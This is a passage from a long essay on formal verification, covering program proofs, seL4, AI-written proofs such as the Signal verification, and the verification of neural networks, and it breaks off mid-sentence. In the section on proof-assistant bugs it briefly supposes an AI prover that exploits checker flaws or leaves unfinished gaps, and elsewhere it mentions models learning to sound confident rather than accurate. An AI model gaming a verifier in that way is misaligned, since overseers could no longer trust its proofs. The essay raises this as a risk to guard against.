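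Easterbrook also called Partridge's picture of software engineering a caricature. He cited Meir Lehman's 1980 classification, in which the specification alone determines correctness only for "S-type" programs. Lehman's "E-type" programs are embedded in the real world, and people judge them by how acceptable and valuable they are. Nearly all large systems are E-type, so ill-defined problems are not unique to AI. Engineers had developed methods for repeatedly building and evaluating such systems, but these methods start from a model supported by some evidence and keep an explicit, up-to-date statement of the requirements. Easterbrook found that RUDE lacked both the initial model and a proper evaluation stage.

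This is a good criticism of RUDE, but making it means accepting much of the original argument, including that complete specification in advance is rare. Partridge and Wilks had ended by suggesting that SPIV and SAT might also be wrong for much ordinary software.

### Unspecified and unspecifiable problems

Several of Dijkstra's opponents in the 1989 debate made the same point about ordinary software. Maarten van Emden, who worked on programming languages, thought proving programs correct would solve only the minor part of the problem, because people don't really know what they want from a complex system. They find out by writing a specification, building a program that meets it, and discovering that they want something else. He wanted students to run their programs to debug the specifications. Richard Karp, a specialist in algorithms, quoted his colleague John Ousterhout, who was building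 an operating system called Sprite. Ousterhout thought large programs tend to be "inherently unspecifiable" because nobody has a clear idea of what they should do, and that many of Sprite's subtlest bugs were mistakes about how the system should behave.

But a problem that nobody has specified may still be specifiable. Dijkstra's 1972 lecture gives the example of programming languages. Programmers in the 1950s understood Fortran largely through the machine and compiler they used. The ALGOL 60 report then used a new notation for grammar to help define a language independently of any machine. More recently, the seL4 operating system kernel was given a formal specification and proof. This shows that an important part of an operating system can be specified, though it doesn't refute Ousterhout, because seL4's designers deliberately kept it small.

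In other cases the specification is missing because nobody has decided what the program should do. Terry Winograd, another critic in the debate, asked how to formally specify what a drawing program does when the user drags the cursor outside the window while drawing a rectangle. The designer can try several behaviours, choose one and write it down, because there is no existing fact to discover. The designers of ALGOL 60 could likewise decide what counted as a legal program, but this approach doesn't work for English because nobody can decree what its speakers will find meaningful.

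A pedestrian detector has a fairly stable standard of correctness, because there is nearly always a fact about whether a person is in the road. Only a formula that expresses this standard in terms of pixels is missing, and better theory might help supply one. The standard for language is less stable because people keep inventing new uses for words, which no theory will prevent.

*Three paradigms of computer science* (Eden, 2007) lists several informal specifications: one program must translate French into English, another must detect a particular person's face in any picture, and a third must never terminate unexpectedly. Engineers can make much of the last one exact, for instance by requiring that the program never divide by zero or read outside its own memory. The translation requirement is still informal, although machines now translate well.

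### Proofs without a complete specification

Many proofs need much less than the complete specification that Partridge and Wilks argued against. A full proof of correctness would show that every behaviour a system can produce belongs to the set of acceptable behaviours, which nobody can fully describe. A more limited proof can show that the system's behaviours all fall within a larger set that is easy to describe, such as those in which a robot arm stays within its cage. If everyone agrees that any behaviour outside this larger set is unacceptable, the proof rules out one kind of failure without defining good behaviour.

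William Scherlis recommended this approach in the 1989 debate. He wanted engineers to prove key properties formally and support the rest by less reliable means, which he described as proving "small theorems about large systems". The approach also fits Dijkstra's firewall if the firewall covers only part of the system. Engineers prove the stated property and judge everything else by what Dijkstra called pleasantness and Partridge and Wilks called adequacy.

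Eden's paper contains an argument that might seem to rule out even small theorems. He distinguishes three views of computer science:

| View | What the field is | How to gain knowledge of a program |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalist | Mathematics | Deduce it from the program text |
| Technocratic | Engineering | Measure reliability with tests |
| Scientific | Natural science | Combine deduction with experiments |

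He places Hoare in the first group, most software engineers in the second, and much of AI in the third, which he prefers. He also distinguishes tests, which lead an engineer to revise the program when they fail, from experiments, which lead a scientist to revise the theory when they contradict it. The distinction is less clear in RUDE, where a disappointing run may lead the programmer to change either the program or the idea of what it should do.

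Eden prefers the scientific view partly because even tiny programs can be unpredictable. His example repeatedly replaces a number s with r × s × (1 − s), where r is fixed. When r = 4, a small difference between two starting values roughly doubles at each step on average, so an error in the tenth decimal place makes any forecast useless after 30 to 40 steps. Eden concludes that deduction can establish some properties of programs, but much of our knowledge of them has to come from experience.

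Although this program is unpredictable in detail, a short proof shows that if s starts between 0 and 1, and r is between 0 and 4, s always stays between 0 and 1. For s in this range, the product s × (1 − s) is never negative, and its largest value is 1/4, when s = 1/2. So the next value of s is at least 0 and at most 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the same reasoning applies to every later value. If s were the position of a valve, an engineer might only need to know that it stays within this range.

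Eden also argues that deduction struggles with programs that rewrite their own instructions. This is a problem for any proof that depends on those instructions, but an engineer can sometimes avoid it by placing a fixed limit outside the part that changes. For example, a strong enough cage will contain the robot arm however its program changes.

The limits of this approach depend more on the property than on the system. A developer can specify that a translation program never sends a document to an outside computer, and could prove it, because the property concerns ordinary written code. Specifying that the program never mistranslates a dosage is much harder, because it requires an exact definition of when two sentences in different languages give the same dosage. Some of the most important safety properties of a system that understands language are about meaning, so they raise the problem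 that Partridge and Wilks identified.

### Machine learning and the dispute

Training a neural network looks like an automated form of RUDE. A network with a single weight, w, multiplies its input by w. If w starts at 1 and a training example has the input 2 and the correct output 6, the network outputs 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The derivative of the error, which is the rate at which it changes as w changes, is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the error. The training algorithm raises w by a small fraction of 16. If that fraction is 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Real training does this for huge numbers of weights and examples.

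The algorithm runs the program, measures the fault and edits the weight, but it has no step corresponding to "Understand". Partridge and Wilks wanted programmers to work out why each version behaved as it did, and hoped for techniques that would make this systematic. Developers found a way to improve programs without that understanding. The method produced systems that translate and hold conversations, tasks for which nobody had a complete specification, so RUDE has proved the more successful way to build such systems. But Partridge and Wilks also wanted RUDE to produce reliable and comprehensible software, which training alone does not do.

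The squared error and the labels still partly specify the problem. The squared error is an exact formula that somebody chose. Developers also hold back some labelled examples to test the finished network, and each of these has a definite right answer, as SAT requires.

In this respect machine learning also resembles a scheme that Partridge and Wilks rejected. In 1983 Robert Balzer, Thomas Cheatham and Cordell Green proposed that programmers stop editing programs and instead edit a formal specification, which software would turn into a program more or less automatically after each change. Partridge and Wilks classed this as SAT because it needed a formal specification throughout. Developers of neural networks similarly spend much of their time changing the data and the objective and retraining, and rarely edit weights by hand. The main difference is that Balzer and his colleagues wanted the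 automatic step to produce a program that met the specification. Training is only meant to reduce an error, and the trained network may still get some of its training examples wrong.

An error score also differs from a safety property because it is usually an average. Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 10 of 10,000 test images. It scores 99.9% whether those ten images have nothing in common or are the only ones that show a person in a wheelchair. A safety property allows no exceptions, so in the second case the detector would violate the property "always detects a person in a wheelchair", but someone would have to specify that property before the detector could be checked against it.

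For open-ended tasks such as conversation, developers often ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network to predict these choices, and use its predictions as the objective. This turns a judgement of adequacy into a number that a training algorithm can increase. It also makes van Emden's advice more pressing, because the algorithm will optimize for whatever the raters prefer. If they prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the system may learn to sound confident, and developers then have to notice this and correct the objective.

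## What a proof of correct software covers and what it assumes

Much software has an exact specification and no trained parts. Critics have still doubted that a proof about such software gives much reason to trust it. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the best-known case for this doubt in 1979, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*.

### Proof as a social process

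They started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. If the result interests others, they look for simpler proofs, generalise it and use it in their own work, which will probably expose any serious mistake. Writing the proof only starts this process, and many published proofs have turned out to be wrong.

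De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that nobody would read proofs about programs, which are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Because nobody will read the proof, they thought it gives the programmer no reason to believe that the program works. They also pointed out that real programs change all the time, and that even a small change may need a new proof. Finally, the step from what people want to a formal specification cannot be formal, so no proof can cover it.

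Dijkstra dismissed an early version of the paper by De Millo and his colleagues as a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. Proof assistants were a better answer to its argument. A proof assistant's kernel checks every line of a 20,000-line proof in the same way, so nobody has to read the proof to find out whether its steps are valid. People do have to trust the kernel, but it is small, and experts read it, argue about it and write rival versions, which is the kind of social process the paper described. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to check the four-colour theorem, whose original proof had relied on computer calculations too long for anyone to follow by hand.

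Proof assistants also help when programs change, because they can recheck the old proof after each edit and report which steps no longer work. They don't help with the informal step of turning what people want into a specification.

### Theorems and machines

The philosopher James Fetzer agreed with De Millo and his colleagues that verification was oversold, but he thought they had the wrong reason. In his 1988 paper *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, he argued that a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many people read it. His own objection concerned what a proof about a program describes.

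A program can be read as instructions for an abstract machine, whose behaviour follows from axioms. On that machine, the instruction to add 1 to q makes q larger by 1 by definition. The same program can also run on a physical computer, where the instruction opens and closes electronic switches. Only observation can support the claim that the stored number then increases by 1, because the result depends on physical cause and effect. Fetzer concluded that a proof about the program does not prove how the physical computer will behave, and that nobody could prove this even in principle.

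In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions, because a table inside the chip lacked five entries. A proof about a program that used division remained valid, but the program could still give a wrong result on that chip.

Ten computer scientists, including Gries and Leveson, wrote to the journal in 1989 saying it should never have published Fetzer's article. They said he was attacking a claim that people in the field did not make, since everyone who worked on verification knew that a proof applied to a model. This was fair to the researchers, but some people did make the claim. Britain's Ministry of Defence had developed a microprocessor called Viper (unrelated to the verification tools of that name), and the company that sold it advertised a proof that the chip conformed to its specification. Avra Cohn, who had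 worked on the proof at Cambridge, published a warning that nobody can verify a physical device, only a description of one. The company sued the ministry in 1991 over how much had been proved, and went out of business before a court ruled.

Machine-checked proof does not answer Fetzer's objection, because a kernel also checks only statements about a model. But engineers can make the model more detailed. Around 1989, researchers at Computational Logic, a company in Texas, proved a compiler, an assembler and a processor design correct and combined the proofs, so that a proof about a program no longer depended on trusting the compiler or the chip's design. They still had to assume that the physical circuits behaved like the logic gates in the design. Manufacturers have tested this domain assumption far more thoroughly than most are tested.

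### The seL4 kernel

De Millo and his colleagues doubted that anyone would verify software of a useful size. The standard counterexample is the operating-system kernel seL4. Such a kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) controls the memory that every other program uses and the messages they exchange, so a fault in it can undo every protection built on top. Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia described their proof of seL4's correctness in the 2009 paper *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*.

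They wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel must do, a more detailed version based on a working prototype, and the C code. They then used Isabelle to prove refinement, which means that the abstract specification allows everything the C code can do. For example, when the kernel chooses which program to run next, the abstract specification allows any program that is ready. The C code follows a particular rule, and the proof shows that this rule always picks a ready program. The proof depends on roughly 150 invariants, which play the same part as the invariant in the division program.

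If the theorem holds, the kernel cannot crash, loop forever, or write past the end of a block of memory, because the abstract specification does not allow any of these failures.

The project took about 20 person-years, some 9 for tools and libraries that later projects could reuse and 11 for the proof about seL4. Designing and programming the kernel took only about 2. The proof is 165,000 lines long, or about 19 lines for each line of C code. De Millo and his colleagues had imagined 67, so they were right that a proof would be much longer than its program. Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code before the proof began, and the proof exposed 144 more. Most were simple slips, such as a missing check on a user-supplied value.

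Klein and colleagues said their proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly and that the hardware, the code that starts the kernel, and about 600 lines of assembly code behaved as expected. In 2013 Thomas Sewell and colleagues removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled program for Arm processors matched the C code. Other researchers proved that seL4 can keep programs from reading or altering each other's data if their permissions are set correctly.

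The proof about reading data covers only the routes that its model includes, and the model leaves out timing. In January 2018 researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let an ordinary program work out the contents of protected memory by timing certain operations. seL4 was vulnerable on those chips, and its developers had to add a defence. The theorems were still true, but the chips did not behave like the machine they described, as Fetzer had warned could happen.

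The proof is still very useful. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned Boeing helicopter on seL4. They gave professional attackers control of one of the virtual computers on board, and the attackers could not break out into the rest of the system.

### Where bugs remain in verified systems

One attack that failed says little about verified software in general. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked more systematically in 2017, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several computers that must agree with each other even when messages arrive late or machines fail. The study covered IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, both verified with Coq. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and the specifications, ran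 tests, and asked of each bug which assumption of the proof it had broken. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no errors in the verified protocols, although such errors are common even in mature, unverified distributed systems. But some of the 16 bugs were serious enough to crash servers or give users wrong results. In Verdi, for instance, the code that read from the network relied on each read returning one complete request, but the internet's usual transmission protocol may deliver a request in pieces. One bug in the tools was worse in principle, because IronFleet's verifier could report success when the program underneath it crashed.

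The three systems were research prototypes, and commercial engineers might have written the connecting code more carefully. Most of the bugs were at the boundary between the verified and unverified parts. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for that boundary that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Compilers show a similar pattern. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which Xavier Leroy and colleagues had proved correct with Coq. Yang's team found errors in its unverified part, but in about six years of computer time they found no case where the verified part compiled a program incorrectly.

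Proof assistants contain bugs too. *Coq Coq Correct!*, by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, meaning one that could let someone prove a false statement. These bugs usually involve unusual combinations of features, so a person honestly trying to prove a true theorem is unlikely to depend on one. The risk is greater if an AI system writes the proof and was rewarded in training whenever the checker accepted its work, since it may learn to exploit whatever gets a proof accepted. Developers can reduce the risk by rechecking each proof with a second, independently written kernel. They also have to look for deliberate gaps, because proof assistants let users mark a step as unfinished (with "sorry" in Lean). A proof with such a gap establishes nothing until someone fills it.

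### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs took so much work that only a few small and important programs were verified. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new interest in verification mainly to AI. Coding agents write programs that no person fully understands, so some other assurance is needed, and they also make proofs much easier to write.

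Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues measured this ability in September 2025 in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They use "vericoding" to mean that a language model receives a formal specification and must write both the program and whatever invariants and proofs the verifier needs. (In "vibe coding", by contrast, the model gets a description in ordinary language and nobody proves anything.) A solution counts only if the verifier accepts it, and the model may not change the specification or leave gaps in the proof. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages:

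| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Part of the difference is probably because Dafny's solver fills in many steps automatically, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them. The three sets also contain different problems, so the percentages aren't a direct comparison of the languages. Adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly change the results. On an easier task, where the model gets a finished Dafny program and only has to supply what the verifier needs, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

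Those models are now more than a year old, and the tasks were small. Lean (2026) describes a larger project, in which Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore worked with Claude to prove that the borrow checker in Move, a language for financial programs on blockchains, reliably rejects programs that might misuse references to stored data. The proof took 39,000 lines of Lean and 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases. Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies, and the part about calls between functions took two days. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude has since written a billion lines of Rocq for a single project.

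De Millo and his colleagues were right that large program proofs would have no readers, because no group of people will read a billion lines. But a verifier can check a proof even if nobody trusts its source. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI agents wrote in the SPARK language, treats the agent as an unreliable producer of code. The agent proposes code together with the annotations that a proof needs. The verifier either proves each claim for all inputs or returns an error message, often with an input that breaks the claim, and the agent tries again. Other checks cover what the proof leaves out. One compares the program's results with published answers, another connects it to other people's software for the same protocols, and a third looks for secrets that might leak through timing.

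AI can also write the specification, but then it's less clear what the proof establishes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. He used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 describe some of the company's software formally, mostly in Lean, and it produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct, because the AI chose what to model, assume and prove.

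### The proof about Signal

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind published a much more ambitious proof, about the encryption in the messaging app Signal, whose protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe a team of AI agents that verified security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. The researchers call it the first proof that connects the security of a widely used cryptographic protocol to the unmodified code that people run.

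The proof covers two parts of the protocol. In the handshake, known as PQXDH, two people agree on a first secret key, even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. Both parts include methods meant to resist future quantum computers. The main properties are:

- **Handshake secrecy.** An attacker who watches the handshake cannot learn the key.
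- **Authentication.** A message that seems to come from a contact really does.
- **Forward secrecy.** Someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security.** After a temporary break-in, later messages become secret again once the two phones have exchanged new keys.

Each property needs an exact definition of the attacker, which cryptographers can give in two ways. In a symbolic model, encryption is perfect, and the attacker can intercept and recombine messages but can open them only with the right key. In a computational model, messages are strings of bits and the attacker may run any feasible calculation. A proof in this model shows that an attack has only a tiny probability of success, as long as certain mathematical problems are hard. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the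 computational proofs deal with attackers who have ordinary computers. Only a symbolic proof covers an attacker with a quantum computer, and it covers only the secrecy of the handshake.

The agents reasoned about the compiled program instead of its source code. They first had to describe in Lean how an Arm processor carries out its instructions and how Linux runs a program. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million lines of Lean concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million show that the compiled program's instructions carry out the protocol. Because the proof covers the machine instructions, it does not rely on the compiler being correct, which Klein and colleagues still had to assume in 2009.

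The total of about 6.5 million lines depends on about 26,000 lines that Lean's kernel could not check and that people have to trust. These contain the security specifications and the description of the processor. If the description gets even one instruction wrong, the theorem could fail to apply to the real processor. Still, a team of experts can read 26,000 lines, and there are 250 lines of proof for each of them.

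People stayed involved mainly in this trusted part. Researchers and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents then wrote the proofs, audited the result, and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. The work took four weeks, whereas proofs on this scale used to take years. (seL4 took twenty person-years, not twenty years as Tom's Hardware states.) DeepMind has not published the cost, and it benefited from earlier verification work for Signal, as Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* notes.

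The agents found no new vulnerabilities. To test whether the specifications would catch real errors, the team put two old bugs back into copies of the program. In both cases the agents proved that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This check is useful because a specification that was too weak would have missed the bugs, but two bugs are a small sample.

The verified program was a small command-line tool, linked to libsignal, that set up two-person conversations and exchanged messages. The proof does not cover the rest of libsignal or the phone app, which could copy a message before encrypting it. It also excludes key generation, although every property above assumes that attackers can't guess the keys. In 2008 the makers of Debian, a version of Linux, discovered that a faulty change had left its encryption software with only about 32,000 possible keys of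 each type and size. An attacker could try them all, however well the rest of the software worked.

### Who checks the specification

Chaudhuri and colleagues report that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Lean's kernel cannot detect mistakes in the specifications.

Wi-Fi security shows how experts can get a specification wrong. When a phone joins a network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved in a formal logic that this exchange keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. Twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack that worked against almost every Wi-Fi device.

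The attacker stops the fourth message from reaching the access point. The access point assumes that its third message was lost and sends it again, and the phone responds by installing the same key a second time. This also resets the counter that the phone uses for encryption. For each packet, the phone combines the key and the counter to produce a string of bits called a keystream, K, and adds it to the message bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. After the reset it uses the same K again. If it encrypts the messages P₁ and P₂ with one keystream, the attacker sees

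C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K,

where ⊕ stands for this kind of addition. Adding the two gives C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂, because the two copies of K cancel. If the attacker can guess P₁, perhaps because it is a standard web request, adding it to the result gives P₂.

The 2005 theorem is true, because the attacker never learns the key and both sides are who they claim to be. But the specification didn't forbid a phone from using the same key and counter twice. The proof by He and colleagues was written by hand, but a proof assistant would have accepted it too.

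In February 2026, a dispute between two cryptography companies revealed another kind of error, one in the specification. CE Labs had written that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) examines libcrux, a library that CE Labs described as formally verified. Symbolic Software found two errors in the library's specification of ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on keys that is meant to resist quantum computers.

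One of the errors concerns rounding. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand a compressed number x, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d, and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the fraction. The specification always added 1,664, which is the right amount for an operation that divides by 3,329. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives (0 + 1,664)/2 = 832, but the correct answer is 0.

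The program rounded correctly, but its specification defined rounding incorrectly. The error survived because the library's build settings made the verifier accept the relevant proofs without checking them, while the documentation listed them as complete. Symbolic Software is wrong to say that finished proofs would have shown the program correct against the wrong definition. The program and the specification give different results, so a sound verifier would have rejected any proof that they agree, and somebody would have noticed the error.

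A proof therefore tests a specification to some extent, because it compares the specification with a program. The test misses a mistake in the specification if the mistake is an omission, as with Wi-Fi, or if the program contains the same mistake. A shared mistake seems more likely when one AI model writes both, since it may misread a standard in the same way twice. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the leaders of the Signal project, has said that he doesn't want AI to set the goals as well as prove them, which he compared to taking an exam you wrote yourself.

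Engineers can check a specification for errors in several ways. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company does this for the cryptographic library in Windows, whose version of ML-KEM it has also verified. Its Lean specification follows the published standard loop by loop, so that a reviewer can compare them side by side. Engineers can also run the specification as a program on the official test values. A single run with x = 0 would have exposed the rounding error in libcrux. They then prove properties that should hold if the specification is right. Agents help to draft the specifications and write most of the proofs, while people concentrate on reviewing the formal version of the standard and the main theorems. Software developers who don't know Lean can read each theorem on a web page and object if it guarantees too little.

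These methods work well for ML-KEM because a committee had already written down exactly what it should do. Without such a document, reviewers can compare the specification only with examples and with their own idea of what the software is for. Researchers measuring how well AI writes specifications have the same difficulty. *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* (2025), a newsletter, describes a test called CLEVER, in which a model must first write a specification and then a program that provably meets it. Language models at the time did badly. CLEVER can grade the specifications because its designers wrote a correct one for each problem and hid it from the models, but a developer of new software has no such reference.

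## How properties of a neural network are proved

Once training ends, a network's weights are fixed numbers, and the network is an exact mathematical function, f. A verifier can therefore work on a precise question about it. The user supplies a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

X corresponds to the precondition of a program and Y to its postcondition. A single input from X whose output lies outside Y is a counterexample and disproves the claim.

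In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel an image. Much of the research since then has concerned local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if it gives the same label to every input whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most δ. For an image, δ = 1/255 usually means that each brightness value may change by at most one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

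Most of the networks that researchers have verified are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If we knew which units had a positive z, we could replace the output of each of those with z and the rest with 0, and the network would become a single linear formula. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. Its inputs divide into regions with flat sides, and within each region the output follows one linear formula. A network with n units has up to 2^n combinations of positive and non-positive sums.

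### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between −1 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of abstract interpretation, gives an upper bound on y with the least computation. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4.

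This bound is too high because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent. The first can output 2 only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1.

A linear relaxation keeps track of the connection. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For z between −2 and 2, the line from 0 at z = −2 to 2 at z = 2 has this property, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Applying this to both units gives

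y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2.

The two x₂ terms cancel, and since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3.

To find the true maximum, we can split the problem into cases:

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Positive | Zero or negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Zero or negative | Positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

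So y is never more than 2, and it reaches 2 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Now suppose the user wants to prove that y is at most 3, or at most 2.5:

| Method | Bound on y | "At most 3" | "At most 2.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | Not settled | Not settled |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | Proved | Not settled |
| Splitting into cases | 2 | Proved | Proved |

All three methods are sound. Intervals and the relaxation are incomplete because they cannot always prove the two properties, even though both are true. Splitting into cases is complete for ReLU networks, but the computation it needs can grow quickly with the number of units. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive units.

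### Abstraction and refinement

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, at the University of Genoa, published one of the earliest methods around 2010. Their networks had one hidden layer and used smooth curves instead of ReLUs. No known procedure can settle every question about formulas that contain such curves. Pulina and Tacchella replaced the network with a coarser version whose inputs and outputs are intervals, as Tacchella explains in the MIRI interview *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*.

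If the coarse version always stays within the permitted range, so does the real network. If it doesn't, the verifier gets a range of inputs that might cause a violation and tries some of them on the real network. If any of them causes a violation, the network is faulty. If none does, the counterexample is "spurious", meaning that the coarse intervals produced it, and the verifier repeats the check with finer intervals.

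We can use the same idea to prove that y is at most 2.5 in the example above. No input makes y exceed 2.5, but the interval bound of 4 is too loose to prove this. So we cut the range of x₂ into four pieces of length 0.5. When x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, x₁ + x₂ is at most 2 and x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.5, so y is at most 2.5. The other three pieces give the same bound, so intervals alone prove the property.

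Refinement may go on forever, though Tacchella says that a reasonable number of rounds was often enough. A successful proof guaranteed that the network's output would stay between a stated minimum and maximum for every permitted input. It did not reveal what rule any neuron followed, but a counterexample showed where the network went wrong, so the user could collect more data there. The method worked only on networks with up to 20 hidden units.

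### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 ReLUs. Its method builds on simplex, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex alone cannot handle ReLUs. Splitting every unit into two cases would allow simplex to be run on each combination, but Reluplex delays the splitting as long as it can. It stores each unit's input and output as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and corrects the violations one at a time.

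In a simplified version of the paper's example, a small network returns its input unchanged for inputs between 0 and 1, and the question is whether its output can be 0.5 or more. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0. It raises the output to 0.5, which forces one ReLU's output up to 0.5 while that unit's input is still 0. It repairs this by raising the unit's input to 0.5, and then raises the network's input to match. All the equations now hold, so an input of 0.5 is an answer, and Reluplex has found it without splitting any unit into cases. In tests, Katz and colleagues split a unit only after five repairs, and splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

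The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, but Reluplex did much better than general-purpose tools. On eight simple test problems with a limit of four hours each, two well-known SMT solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and a commercial optimiser solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they feared was too large for certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. The previous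 advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network to use. The network's five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, among them:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
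| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
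| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |

The 35 violations were acceptable because the specification was too strict. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can rank last even when the intruder is far away. The violation in the last row was a real error because the network disagreed with the table it was meant to imitate. Its developers planned to retrain it.

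These properties could be written down because the inputs are physical quantities. "The intruder is directly ahead" is a condition on an angle and a distance, and the table supplied a standard for good advice. But the proofs cover only the advice, and whether that advice keeps two aircraft apart also depends on how they fly.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary inputs to one network. At three of them, the advice stayed the same for every change to the input of up to 0.1. At the other two, some changes of up to 0.05 altered the advice, but none of up to 0.025 did. Larger ranges took much longer to check. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

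### Bound propagation with branching

The best current verifiers use a method called branch and bound. They start with bounds that are quick to compute and split into cases only where those bounds are too loose. In the example, the relaxation over the whole range gives an upper bound of 3 on y, which is too loose to prove that y is at most 2.5, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂.

If x₁ + x₂ is zero or negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so this branch is finished. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the first ReLU outputs exactly x₁ + x₂. Relaxing the other one gives

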